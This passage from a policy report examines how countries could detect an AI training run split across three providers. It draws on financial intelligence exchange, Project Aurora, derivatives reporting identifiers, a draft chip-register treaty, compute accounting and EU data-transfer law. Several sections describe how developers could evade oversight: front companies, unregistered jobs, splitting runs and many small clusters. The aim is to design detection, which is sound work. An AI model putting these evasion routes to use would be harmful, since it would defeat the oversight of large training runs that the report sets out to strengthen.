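It is hard to tell how well the system works. AMLA found that units often attach documents that vary in format and detail, which leads to incomplete requests and time-consuming questions. Part of the problem begins earlier, because companies report suspicions differently from country to country, as AMLA (2026) noted in another consultation. The EDPS cited a Commission finding that recurrent technical faults in the old FIU.net led units to exchange and match less data.

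AMLA had no data on exchanges between financial intelligence units when it assessed the costs and benefits of its templates, and it decided that collecting the data would burden the units too much. Its assessment does not include how often requests went unanswered or what share of reports led to an investigation. The OECD does publish how many authorities answer tax requests within six months.

About 170 officials, bankers and other specialists who met in Vilnius in October 2026 concluded that financial intelligence units still receive reports they cannot match across borders (GCFFC, *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age*, 2026). They also found that nobody measures how much crime the system prevents, although companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on compliance. An exchange of computing records would be small enough for its members to count the reports, answers and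 resulting cases.

### Project Aurora

The best evidence that pooled data reveals divided flows of money comes from a simulation called *Project Aurora*. The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks and is unrelated to the US export-control bureau with the same initials, completed the project's first phase in 2023. Researchers generated two months of artificial payments among 155,250 people and companies who used 29 financial institutions in six countries. They hid money laundering in the data, including "smurfing", in which launderers split cash deposits to stay below reporting thresholds.

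The researchers then compared detection using data from each institution alone, from each country, and from all six countries together. Fixed rules, which imitate common practice in banks, found at most 25 per cent of the launderers when each institution worked alone. Machine-learning models found more than twice as many. The best model, which learns from connections between accounts, found about 80 per cent when given the payments of all six countries.

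Real banks could hardly pool raw payment data, so the researchers repeated the test with privacy protection. They first tried to encrypt all the data in a form that still allows calculations, but the result was too large to process. In the pooled arrangements, they instead encrypted only the identities and added random noise to the transactions. In other arrangements, the participants trained a shared detection model without sending each other their records.

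| Arrangement | Share of launderers found |
|---|---|
| Each institution alone, using fixed rules | Up to 25 per cent |
| Each country pools its own data | About 60 per cent |
| Institutions keep their data and train a shared model | Between 60 and 70 per cent |
| Each country pools its own data, and countries train a shared model | 70 per cent |
| All six countries pool their data | About 75 per cent |

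In the project, moving from national to cross-border pooling raises the share of launderers found from 60 to 75 per cent, a gain of a quarter. The headline result is that cross-border pooling finds three times as many launderers as current practice, but this compares machine learning on pooled data with fixed rules on separate data, so much of that larger gain comes from the better method.

These percentages refer to individual launderers, and countries can find many of them without learning who works with whom. When countries trained a shared model but kept their data at home, each still saw only the part of a network inside its own borders. They could see how the parts fitted together only when all six countries pooled their data. For detecting a split training run, this result matters more than the percentages, because no part of the run breaks the rule by itself.

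The simulation's conditions favoured pooling. Every institution used the same format and left no field empty, which is far from the situation AMLA describes. The best models also learned from transactions already labelled as lawful or criminal. Nobody could train a model this way to recognise compute structuring, because there are no publicly confirmed cases. In July 2025 the BIS Innovation Hub announced a second phase that will include tests in real-world conditions.

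Computing records would be easier to handle than payment records in one respect, because there would be few enough of them to encrypt completely. But random noise would be a bigger problem. In a run as close to the threshold as the one in the example, fairly small errors in the three figures could hide the breach.

Aurora also provides only limited support for Ma3tch, because its models searched all payments, including lawful ones, and it did not test private set intersection. Its results therefore support pooling complete records, which is closer to tax authorities' automatic exchange than to matching suspicious cases.

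### What might make a computing job suspicious

Exchanging only suspicious cases exposes fewer law-abiding companies than automatic exchange does, and an analyst can judge each case on its details. However, countries can exchange a case only after someone has found it suspicious.

A mismatch between a customer's explanation and the provider's measurements is more useful to the provider than the size of a job, which would reveal little. A customer might say that it runs a public chatbot while its chips work at a constant rate day and night and hardly any requests arrive from outside. A provider might also wonder about a new company with no products and few staff if someone else pays its bill, which would be about $56 million for a third of the example run.

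Other signs suggest links between jobs. The customer may load a file of several terabytes at the start and send out a similar one at the end, as it would when continuing a run from another site. Its servers may exchange data at regular intervals with another company's data centre. Or one customer may stop just below a reporting threshold, and another with the same payment details may begin the next day.

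All of these have innocent explanations. A company that adapts an existing model also begins by loading a large file, and developers split runs across sites to get enough electricity. A provider would have to ask the customer for an explanation and judge the answer, but it has a financial reason to accept a weak one. If, like banks, it received no feedback on its reports, it would also struggle to improve its judgement.

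A careful developer might not need to lie. It could truthfully tell each of the three providers that it is training a language model, pay its own bills, and not mention the other two sites. The providers would then have little reason to file a report, and the authorities would connect the jobs only if providers had to report every large job, suspicious or not.

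## Derivatives reporting and the use of common identifiers

Derivatives regulators require firms to report trades whether or not anything looks suspicious. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a company's debt. The parties to an over-the-counter (OTC) derivative make the contract directly with each other instead of on an exchange. During the 2008 financial crisis, authorities could not see who owed what to whom under these contracts. In 2009 the G20 countries agreed that firms should report every OTC derivative trade to a trade repository, which Banque de France's *Trade repositories* (2018) defines as a central electronic record of transactions. A repository collects the reports, checks and reconciles them, and gives authorities access.

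### Why the reports did not add up

By September 2014, 25 derivatives repositories in 11 jurisdictions were operating or had announced that they would, according to the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2014), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The repositories used different formats and followed different national rules.

For example, a bank in country A might sell a fund in country B $100 million of insurance against a company's default. The bank reports the trade to a repository in A, and the fund reports it to one in B. Adding up the two repositories' records gives $200 million. Some countries require reports from both parties and others from only one, so halving the total would not fix this.

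Authorities could also underestimate a bank's exposure. A bank may trade through subsidiaries in several countries, each with its own name and registration number, and its supervisor has to find them all to work out the group's total.

According to a consultation draft of the FSB's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC derivatives data* (2014), duplicates can still be found if the records name the parties. An analyst can treat two records with the same parties, terms and times as probably one trade, accepting some errors. Duplicates cannot be found if the repositories have removed all names or have already added the trades together.

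The same would be true of computing jobs. If countries A, B and C sent each other only annual totals for each company, nobody could tell when a data centre and a reseller had reported the same job. The countries would have to exchange records of individual jobs.

### Codes for the company, the trade and the product

Regulators devised three codes to solve these problems. The legal entity identifier (LEI) is a 20-character code for a company or other organisation. A company gets its code from one of several accredited issuers, and unlike a taxpayer number, the code is the same in every country. The company must also name its direct and ultimate parents if they include it in their consolidated accounts, though it can decline for certain reasons. The Regulatory Oversight Committee (ROC), which public authorities set up in 2012, oversees the system. More than 65 authorities from over 40 jurisdictions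 have committed to supporting it, according to the ROC.

The unique transaction identifier (UTI) is a code for a single trade. Both parties must put the same code in their reports, so they need to know which of them creates it. International guidance lists rules to apply in order. As the ROC's *UTI FAQs* (2024) explain, the last rule is for each party to write its LEI backwards. The party whose reversed code comes first in alphanumeric order creates the UTI, or has someone else do so. This is arbitrary, but both parties get the same answer without negotiating. An authority that combines data from several repositories can then keep one record for each UTI and delete the rest.

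The unique product identifier (UPI) is a 12-character code for a type of contract. The Derivatives Service Bureau, an industry body, issues the codes, and each one points to a standard description of the product. Authorities can use UPIs to add up contracts of the same kind even if firms describe them differently, but UPIs do not reveal duplicates.

A central bank might use all three codes to find out how much insurance a bank has sold against a particular government's default. It would collect records from every repository, pick out the right contracts by product and underlying debt, find the bank and its subsidiaries by their LEIs, remove duplicates by UTI, and add up what is left.

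### Where to combine the records

The feasibility study compared three ways to combine data from different repositories. All three could also work for computing jobs.

| Option | Where the records stay | Who removes duplicates | How country A would find all parts of the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central database | In the database, which regularly copies them from the repositories | The operator of the database | It would ask the database for the total |
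| Central catalogue | In the repositories, while the catalogue lists where to find them | The operator of the catalogue | It would ask the catalogue, which would fetch the records from A, B and C |
| Collection by each authority | In the repositories | The authority that asks for the data | It would ask B and C separately, under each country's rules |

The final study found the first two options "highly preferable" to the third, but only the third was available. That option met only part of authorities' needs beyond policing market abuse. One difficulty is that an authority must know which repository has the records it needs.

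The catalogue has an advantage over the database for computing records because most details could stay in the country where the job ran. Country A might learn from the catalogue that B and C hold records of the same run, and retrieve only those. A database would need an operator that every country trusts with all its records, such as the central body that some researchers propose for AI.

Both options had legal problems. In 2014, repositories in Brazil, India, Russia and Turkey could send data only to national authorities. Some countries also limited the purposes for which a repository could share data, but a repository that regularly fed a central database would not know who would later use the records, or why. The Board chose to study the necessary legal changes before deciding whether to build anything. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Feasibility study on approaches to aggregate OTC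 derivatives data* (2014), the final study recommended that work on a central mechanism not wait for the global identifiers.

### Results by 2026

Countries have mostly kept their promises on derivatives reporting. The FSB's *OTC Derivatives Market Reforms* (2022) found reporting rules in force in 23 of 24 member jurisdictions, covering more than 80 per cent of new trades. The exception, South Africa, had no licensed repository.

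The identifiers took longer. The Board recommended that regulators introduce the UPI by the third quarter of 2022, according to JD Supra. The United States was first to require it, in January 2024. A-Team Insight's *Firms in the US Prepare to Meet Compliance Date for UPI* gives later dates in 2024 for the European Union, Britain, Australia and Singapore, and April 2025 for Japan, more than fifteen years after the G20's agreement. The rules on who creates a UTI are now part of American, EU, British, Australian and Singaporean regulations, according to Perrott's *Unique Transaction Identifier (UTI) Explained*.

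One reason for the delay may be that nobody can order national regulators to act. A practitioner told the trade publication FOW (2021) that the ROC has no authority over them and can only observe, comment and try to influence them. Countries also still disagreed about whether one or both parties to a trade should report it.

Progress on legal barriers is harder to measure. The FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018) followed up a 2015 review and found that all but three member jurisdictions had removed or addressed barriers to full reporting. Five still let firms hide the other party's identity in some trades, typically no more than 5 per cent. Twelve had removed, or were removing, barriers that kept foreign authorities or additional domestic ones from accessing the data. This figure combines finished and unfinished changes, and foreign and domestic access, so it does not show how many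 countries a foreign regulator could get data from.

No authority yet appears to have a global view of the derivatives market. The 2014 draft warned that even if every country had reporting rules, no authority would have this view unless governments built a central mechanism. There is no sign that they have built one. Instead, authorities have increasingly combined data from several repositories themselves, as Finadium noted in its summary of the Board's 2019 progress report, although the Board liked this option least.

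Recent work on hedge funds and other nonbank financial firms has met similar obstacles. The FSB's *Leverage in Nonbank Financial Intermediation* (2025) recommends that authorities work with foreign counterparts on data sharing "where appropriate". Swissinfo reported that the FSB had softened an earlier proposal for authorities to share information proactively. In *FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots* (November 2026), Wood reported that data-sharing rules were hampering efforts to deal with threats in government bond markets.

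Derivatives regulators had to add common codes to reporting systems that were already running and handled a huge number of trades. AI authorities would handle far fewer records and have few existing systems to change, so they could require common codes from the start. But changing the laws on who may see the records would be no easier for them.

### An identifier for the example run

The LEI would work for computing customers without any changes. A training run would need its own code, similar to the UTI, that stays the same in every country where part of the run takes place.

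The developer of the example run could register it with country A's AI authority before training starts. It would give its LEI, the planned total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the country and size of each part. The authority would issue a run identifier, say R, with a number for each part. The developer would give R-1 to its provider in A, R-2 to the one in B and R-3 to the one in C. Each provider would include its code in its report, along with the customer's LEI, the number and type of chips, and the dates. Any authority with access to all the reports could then find the three parts by searching for R.

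The part numbers prevent double counting. If the provider in C is a small cloud company that rents its chips from a larger operator, both might report the job. The four reports would then add up to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, but two of them would carry the code R-3, so the authorities would count that part once and get the correct total. The cloud company would have to pass the code on to the operator, as one party to a trade passes on the UTI. If the two reports gave different numbers of chips, the authorities would know that one of them was wrong.

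The codes also reveal missing reports when everyone is honest. If C's report were lost or late, A and B would see that R-3 was missing and which country should have sent it. They would also know from the registration that the whole run was due to exceed the threshold, which they could not tell from their own two reports.

Run identifiers would also reduce false alarms. If a company trained ten separate models, each with its own identifier, the authorities could see ten small runs instead of one large total, although they might still check that the models were separate.

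Identifying training runs consistently requires a clear rule about when one run ends and another begins. Derivatives regulators have had the same difficulty with clearing, in which a central institution steps in between the two parties to a trade. Some countries treat a cleared trade as a modified version of the original, while others require firms to report that the original has ended and new trades have begun. Similarly, a developer might end a run at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, save the model, and register the remaining 4 × 10^25 FLOP as a new run. Anyone who continues training an existing model should therefore have to state the identifier of the earlier run, so that authorities can add up all the computation used to train it.

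The run identifier should be a random code. A unique transaction identifier (UTI) for derivatives is based on codes that identify the parties, so repositories have to remove it to make records fully anonymous, and then they can't find duplicates. With random codes, countries A, B and C could add up the parts of a run without sending each other the developer's name, which would stay in A's register until another country had a reason to ask for it.

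Reports could also arrive much sooner than tax records do. In 2014, most countries with reporting rules for derivatives gave firms less than three days to report. If providers had to report each job within three days of its start, and the three parts of the example run took place at the same time, the authorities would know about all of them about eleven weeks before the run reached 10^26 FLOP.

### Jobs without an identifier

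A developer that wants to hide a run will not register it, so its jobs will have no run identifier. A missing identifier would be a warning sign only if every training job above the reporting floor needed one, including jobs that belong to small, lawful runs. If only runs above 10^26 FLOP needed one, a provider would see nothing wrong with a job of 4 × 10^25 FLOP that had no identifier.

Large jobs other than training, such as running a chatbot, would have no training run to register. If providers relied on measurements to tell these jobs from unregistered training, they would mistake some of them for it. It would be simpler to require a code and a declared purpose for every large job, so that providers could refuse to start any job without a code. EU rules similarly bar investment firms from making reportable trades for a client company that has no legal entity identifier (LEI).

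A careful developer could no longer rely on saying nothing about its other sites. It would have to either register the whole run or lie to an authority, and a lie is easier to prove and punish than failing to volunteer information.

A developer might lie and register one training run as three separate runs of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. If it did so in its own name, or through subsidiaries that correctly state their parent, authorities could use the legal entity identifiers (LEIs) to connect the three and ask whether they were really one run. But front companies owned by different individuals would have no common parent, so all three runs would have valid LEIs and none would stand out.

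Derivatives reporting has a safeguard that computing lacks. Where both parties must report, each one reports the whole trade, so if one leaves it out, regulators can still find it in the other's report. When a training run is split between providers, each provider can confirm only its own part, and only the developer knows that the parts belong together.

The codes also have no effect in a country that does not require them. If C stayed out of the system, the developer could register only the parts in A and B, and the reports from those two countries would match the registration.

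## A treaty with a central register of chips

Customer reports and run identifiers fail if nobody reports the job. The chips still leave traces, because a factory makes them, a seller ships them, and they use electricity. Some researchers have therefore proposed that an international body register AI chips and check how their owners use them.

An early draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues wrote a full treaty with fifteen articles. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until someone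 can build it safely. Their treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China, and a central technical body to keep the register of chips.

### What members would have to report

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American legal threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval, and smaller ones need none. Members must also keep every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s in a facility they have declared to the central body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect few private individuals.

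| What a member must provide | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in each cluster, and the links between them | Central body | Within 120 days, then at least every 90 days |
| Notice of any planned transfer of chips | Central body | 14 days before the transfer |
| Code, data and estimated FLOP of any run above 10^22 FLOP | Central body, under supervision | Before the run starts |
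| Any forbidden run it discovers | Central body | None stated |
| An answer to another member's concern | The member that raised it | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, clarification in 5 days |

Financial intelligence units, by comparison, aim to answer within about six weeks. Under the draft, members may also watch each other with satellites and other means, and must not hide anything from this surveillance. They do not have to spy, but a member that discovers a forbidden run by any method must report it and halt it.

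Each third of the example run is 40 times the limit, so Country A would have to stop its part even if it knew nothing about the parts in B and C. The low limit therefore removes most of the need to connect the parts. Governments that want to regulate large runs rather than ban them would keep a higher threshold, and would still have to recognise that the three jobs are one run.

The advance reports could help them do so. If all three countries submitted the developer's code and data, the central body might notice the same program at three sites, or a job in B that starts from the file a job in A produced. Using a different company in each country would not hide this. But developers would have to show an international body some of their most valuable secrets.

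A developer could try to avoid the register by using only clusters of 16 H100s. It would need about 2,200 such clusters to finish the example run in 100 days. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) states that the original definition, which counted only computing power, left room for secret networks of small sites. MIRI then added the limit on memory. It estimates, using simulations that extrapolate from published experiments, that the limit forces an evader to use five times as many sites and nearly doubles the cost.

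### Compute accounting

Heim and colleagues use "compute accounting" to mean measuring how much computation a customer uses. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, for checking whether declared jobs explain nearly all the work that a data centre's chips have done. The paper combines this with a chain-of-custody check, in which inspectors trace random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Together, the two checks compare the chips that companies have made and sold with the chips and work that their owners declare.

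Suppose the provider in country C hides its part of the example run, so no customer record exists. According to sellers' records, buyers in C have received 100,000 H100s. C can document that owners sent 6,000 of these abroad and destroyed 2,400, which leaves 91,600. But C's data centres have registered only 80,000. The missing 11,600 could perform 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Adding that to the known total from A and B would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

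This gap gives the other countries a specific reason to question C. A customer list with a name missing would not give them one. The gap does not prove that anyone trained a model, because the chips may be in a warehouse, or a smuggler may have taken them to another country. Comparing Taiwan's and China's figures for server trade, which do not match, is a crude version of the same check.

The provider might instead register all its chips but not declare the job. If it has 20,000 H100s and power meters show that they all ran for 100 days, the total is 2 million chip-days. Declared jobs account for 840,000 of these. The remaining 1.16 million are exactly what the developer's third of the run requires.

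A cleverer provider could claim that a lawful job of 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP kept all 20,000 chips busy. The job would have run at only 17 per cent of the chips' peak speed. At the usual 40 per cent, 8,400 chips would have been enough. Inspectors could ask why the job was so slow, and compare the chips' power use with what they would expect from such a job.

But honest jobs also vary in speed. Baker and colleagues note that chips can run at below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent of their peak, depending on the work and how well engineers have set it up. They suggest helping inefficient operators reach the expected speed, so that fewer come under suspicion.

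Small counting errors can also hide part of a run. If C had 500,000 H100s, the hidden third would use 2.3 per cent of them, and an auditor who could count only to within 5 per cent would miss it. Splitting a run makes it harder to detect by accounting too, because each country has a smaller gap to find. A central body could notice that three countries had unexplained gaps at the same time, though their counting errors would also add up.

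### Finding chips and checking where they are

New chips are relatively easy to follow. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Under the draft, monitors would track each AI chip from the factory until its owner installs it in a declared facility. The chips already sold are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is nearly three times the 34,800 chips in the example run.

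Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on how many chips nobody monitors, not on their share of the total, so old chips are worth looking for even if, as some critics say, new ones will soon outnumber them. They would search sales records from the past few years, interview data-centre builders, look for unusual electricity use and pay owners to hand chips in. In their timetable, authorities begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Reaching the smallest takes up to two years. All three sites in the example run would be in the first group.

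Once a chip is on the register, others can check its location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises an analysis by Brass and Aarne, who think several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

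Such a check would show that chips registered in C had moved to another continent, but not what they were computing. It also would not find chips whose owners never installed the software. Scher and colleagues therefore treat it as a supplement. They consider it useful mainly against private evaders, because a government could probably defeat it.

Inspectors would have to settle the remaining doubts. Under the draft, a member can ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the coalition's Executive Council agrees, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, which is fast enough to make a difference for a 100-day training run. Each country can receive at most 20 such inspections a year, unless the Council changes the limit.

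However, the Council at first consists only of the United States and China, and it must approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their own intelligence services for verification, but other members may have no comparable services.

Inspections are also less effective against a run spread over many small sites. For this reason, Baker and colleagues regard them as a supplement and expect more from chip tracing and whistleblowers, which lose little effectiveness as the number of sites grows. A network of hidden sites needs people to build and maintain it, and any of them could report it.

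### Who would see all the parts

Unlike national authorities, a central body would receive records from A, B and C without having to know in advance whom to ask, and it could add them up without each country's consent. Derivatives regulators preferred a central mechanism for similar reasons, but they never got one.

But country A's own regulator might still see only its part of the run. The central body must give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, but other members have no such right. The Council may share sensitive information with members it invites to its discussions, and in a dispute it provides what it considers appropriate. If A, B and C were Malaysia, Brazil and France, US and Chinese officials could see the whole example run, while the three host governments would have to wait to be told about it.

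The register would also be an attractive target for spies, because it would list the location and contents of every sizeable cluster. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Their safeguards include supervised access to code and data, logs of who looked at what, and a ban on inspectors removing storage devices. These make theft harder, but they don't constrain the two governments that receive the information lawfully.

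Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could examine a developer's code and data on computers that both sides have secured, which would release only a short result such as "pass" or "fail". The researchers consider lists of chips less sensitive than code or models, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A central body that only adds up the parts of a run could work with only these short results, but inspectors under the draft treaty also have to approve the training methods.

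Members would give up a good deal of sovereignty. Before any run above 10^22 FLOP in any member country, American and Chinese inspectors would have to be present and give written approval, and either side could refuse. The draft also allows for devices that let the Council switch off chips if it cannot verify how their owners use them. Ansari expects many states to reject remote shutdown if one country controls it, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, often used as a model for such treaties, has no comparable power over nuclear plants.

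Scher and colleagues defend the Council's composition by saying that it reflects where AI power lies and that other influential states could join. Companies would still own their chips and could run existing models on them. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could be effective even without the countries that refuse to join.

The most immediate objection is that governments have not asked for such a treaty. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will did not exist, but they expect it to appear if leaders come to understand the danger. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) adds that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can check each other's compliance. If so, better verification technology might increase support, though probably not among governments that object to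 the ban.

### What could start without a treaty

A national regulator can order companies to hand over records and punish those that lie, but a treaty body has to check governments, which may be helping to hide the training run. The treaty body needs evidence that does not depend on their honesty, and Ansari finds that most of the tools for gathering it are among the least developed. The table uses Ansari's ratings from April 2026.

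| Tool | Readiness | What a treaty would add |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records of chips and hours | Usable now | A way to check what governments pass on |
| Physical inspections | Usable now | A right to enter sites abroad |
| Register of chips | Needs engineering but no basic research | A duty to declare chips to other countries |
| Location checks by signal timing | Needs engineering but no basic research | A duty to let others query the chips |
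| Tamper-resistant meters on chips that count FLOP | Needs research | A requirement to build them into all new chips |
| Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Needs research | A duty to supply the proof |

Developing chips with built-in meters would take 18 months to four years, and the new chips would then take about four more years to spread. Ansari warns that governments can impose such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that in a pessimistic scenario this leverage fades by about 2032.

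Existing chips have security features that might serve some of these purposes, but Baker and colleagues doubt that these features would withstand a determined government. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion. Adding sensors and devices that read the traffic between chips could cost less, but engineers still have to design and test many of them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, although nobody knows how reliable they would be.

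Ansari recommends that countries start agreeing on standards for chip registers and customer checks now. They could follow the example of the Financial Action Task Force, whose members apply common rules and review each other without a formal treaty. Scher and colleagues also describe modest early stages, in which the United States and China would confidentially tell each other the locations and sizes of their data centres once a year, and would give notice of major training runs. Other countries could join voluntarily and use the same reporting format.

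Countries A, B and C could go a little further by keeping compatible registers and comparing them with chip sellers' records. American export licences could supply some of the sales figures. A and B would then know if 11,600 chips were missing in C, but they could not send inspectors to look for them unless C agreed.

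## Privacy, secrecy and blocking laws

Countries A, B and C could compare records without a new international body, but only if their laws allow the records to leave the country. Suppose A is France, B is the United States and C is China, and each hosts a third of the example run. Their laws protect different parts of the same record. Many of the strictest rules apply when a company answers a foreign government's request directly, and are less restrictive when governments exchange records under an agreement.

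### Sorting the records

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people. It does not protect companies, so it normally does not cover a company's name and registration number. It does cover an owner's date of birth, and usually the internet addresses from which staff manage the account, because a provider can often work out who was using them.

The amount of computing a company rents is not personal data, but it may be a trade secret. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A rival that knew the developer had rented 11,600 H100s for 100 days could estimate the size of the developer's next model. The rival would learn more from the total for all three countries than from any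 one provider.

| Record from the example run | Personal data under the GDPR? | Other reasons for secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's name, address and registration number | Usually not | Few, since company registers are mostly public |
| Developer's ultimate parent company | No | Few |
| Individual owners' names, dates of birth and nationalities | Yes | Owners' personal safety |
| Internet addresses used to manage the account | Usually | Network security |
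| Company bank account that pays the bill | Usually not | Banking confidentiality |
| 11,600 H100s for 100 days, or 4 × 10^25 FLOP | No | Trade secrets |
| Amount and destination of data leaving the site | Usually not | Trade secrets, network security |
| Declared purpose of the job | No | Trade secrets |
| Exact location of the chips | No | Physical and national security |

The authorities can therefore do most of the adding up without personal data. Company numbers can usually link the three jobs, and officials need individuals' names mainly when front companies share no corporate parent. A law could keep names out of the routine exchange and allow their release only for jobs that company records leave unexplained.

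The customer checks that Egan and Heim propose would collect a lot of personal information, including the identities of directors and board members, and the aliases, places of birth, home addresses and government identity numbers of key staff and beneficial owners. A provider might need these details to make sure that a customer is genuine, but a foreign authority would need only a few of them to recognise when the same owner appears twice.

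Foreign officials cannot count on being able to look up a company's owners themselves. In 2022, in *WM and Sovim*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) struck down the rule giving the general public access to registers of beneficial owners. Allioui (2026), in *The interplay between corporate transparency and personal data protection*, calls that judgment a serious setback for the fight against money laundering. The Court took up public access to shareholder information in September 2026, in *Jautiva*. Both cases concern public access, so a US official who wants to know who owns a French customer may have to ask a French authority.

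### Personal data that leaves the EU

Personal data can move freely between France, Spain and Finland. To send it outside the EU, an authority or company must rely on one of the grounds in Chapter V of the GDPR.

The simplest legal basis for sending personal data out of the EU is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does. Britain and South Korea have one, but China does not. The decision for the United States covers only companies that join a certification scheme, so a French authority could not use it to send owners' names to the Commerce Department.

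Without an adequacy decision, public bodies can still transfer personal data abroad under their own arrangements, as Article 46 of the GDPR allows. They can sign a legally binding agreement with suitable safeguards, which doesn't need a data protection regulator's approval, or a non-binding administrative arrangement, which does need approval and must give people enforceable rights. European securities regulators chose a non-binding arrangement in 2019 for exchanges with their counterparts abroad, and AI authorities could do the same.

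Article 49 lists exceptions for cases where neither of these is available. One allows a transfer that is "necessary for important reasons of public interest". Recital 112, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, gives examples, including exchanges between competition authorities, between tax or customs administrations, and between financial supervisors. It doesn't mention AI authorities, but the list is not exhaustive. EU law or the sender's national law must recognise the public interest. The AI Act's rules on systemic risk probably meet this test, but an American interest in export control would not by itself.

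The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, said in its 2018 guidelines that authorities should not use the public-interest exception for large-scale, systematic transfers. If the three countries exchanged records of 1,000 jobs a year, each naming five owners or managers, they would send data on at most 5,000 people. That is a small number, but a monthly schedule would still make the transfers systematic. The exception would suit a single inquiry about the example run's developer, but a regular exchange of names would need an agreement under Article 46.

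Article 48 deals with orders from foreign authorities to companies. If the Commerce Department ordered the French provider to name its customer's owners, EU law would recognise the order only if it was based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. The provider could still send the names if it had another ground under Chapter V. Otherwise it would risk a fine of up to 4 per cent of its group's worldwide turnover.

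The US remote-access rule could already put European data centres in this position, because a licence application may have to include what they learn about who owns their customers. The company would send the names directly to a foreign government, so no French authority would have checked whether the transfer was lawful.

### The Belgian dispute over bank data

A dispute in Belgium shows that an exchange between governments may not be legally safe, even between tax authorities, which recital 112 gives as an example. Under a 2014 agreement that carries out the American law FATCA, Belgian banks report accounts held by US citizens to Belgium's finance ministry, which sends the data to the American tax authority.

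Many of the account holders are "accidental Americans", US citizens by birth with hardly any ties to the country. According to Mayer Brown's *EU Court of Justice to Examine GDPR Compliance of FATCA-Related Bank Data* (2026), the complaint came from a dual national and the Association of Accidental Americans.

In May 2023 the Belgian Data Protection Authority found the transfers unlawful and prohibited them. The ministry appealed, and that December the Market Court in Brussels annulled the decision because the authority had not given sufficient reasons (Slaughter and May's *International transfers in the limelight again with Belgian decision on FATCA*). The case went back to a differently composed chamber of the authority, which reached the same result on 24 April 2025.

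The authority gave fuller reasons this time. According to Regfollower, the agreement set no clear objectives for the transfers, and the ministry sent more data than it needed to fight tax fraud. *Spanien vill luckra upp GDPR* (Colliander, 2026) adds that the ministry lacked a legal basis, had not assessed the effects on privacy and had not informed the people concerned, and that the United States did not send equivalent data back. The authority also stressed that the exceptions in Article 49 are not meant to legitimise continuous, large-scale transfers. It gave the ministry a year to fix the transfers, which otherwise had to stop from 26 April 2026 (EY's *Belgium*).

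The ministry appealed again. On 4 December 2025 the Market Court referred 13 questions to the CJEU, as the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *FATCA* (2025) reports. Some ask whether such an agreement complied with the data protection law in force before the GDPR. Others concern Article 96 of the GDPR, which keeps older international agreements in force if they complied with that earlier law. The rest deal with transfers under the GDPR, including the safeguards in Article 46 and the public-interest exception. The CJEU has not yet answered.

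A ruling in the ministry's favour might not help AI authorities much. If it rested on Article 96, it would protect only agreements made before 24 May 2016, so it would not cover a new agreement on computing records. The court's answers on safeguards and public interest matter more, because they would apply to any exchange between an EU authority and a foreign one.

EU governments have sought to change the GDPR without waiting for the ruling, using the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. In March 2026 Germany asked for automatic exchange of tax data with non-EU countries to remain possible, and said it was open to a special solution for tax based on the existing multilateral agreements (Council of the EU, *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, 2026). Spain proposed an amendment to Article 49 in April, and by June the governments' draft contained a clarification on tax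 transfers (Tar and Newman, *EU considering more clarity on tax-related data transfers in digital law reform*, 2026). Colliander describes wording under which such transfers may be necessary for important reasons of public interest. At the end of September Spain also proposed an article for the EU's directive on tax cooperation, setting out when authorities may transfer data repeatedly.

EU governments agreed their common position on 21 October (Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026)). Five days later, the head of a group for accidental Americans urged the Data Protection Board to confirm that its limits on large-scale transfers would still apply to tax data, according to Law360's *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps*. Parliament has not yet settled its position, and the member in charge is aiming for a committee vote before February 2027. An exception written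 for tax would not change the rules for computing records.

The Belgian decision is nevertheless a useful guide for anyone who drafts a law on exchanging computing records.

| Objection to the bank data transfers | What a law on computing records would have to specify |
|---|---|
| No clear objectives | One purpose, such as finding training runs above a stated threshold, and a ban on other uses |
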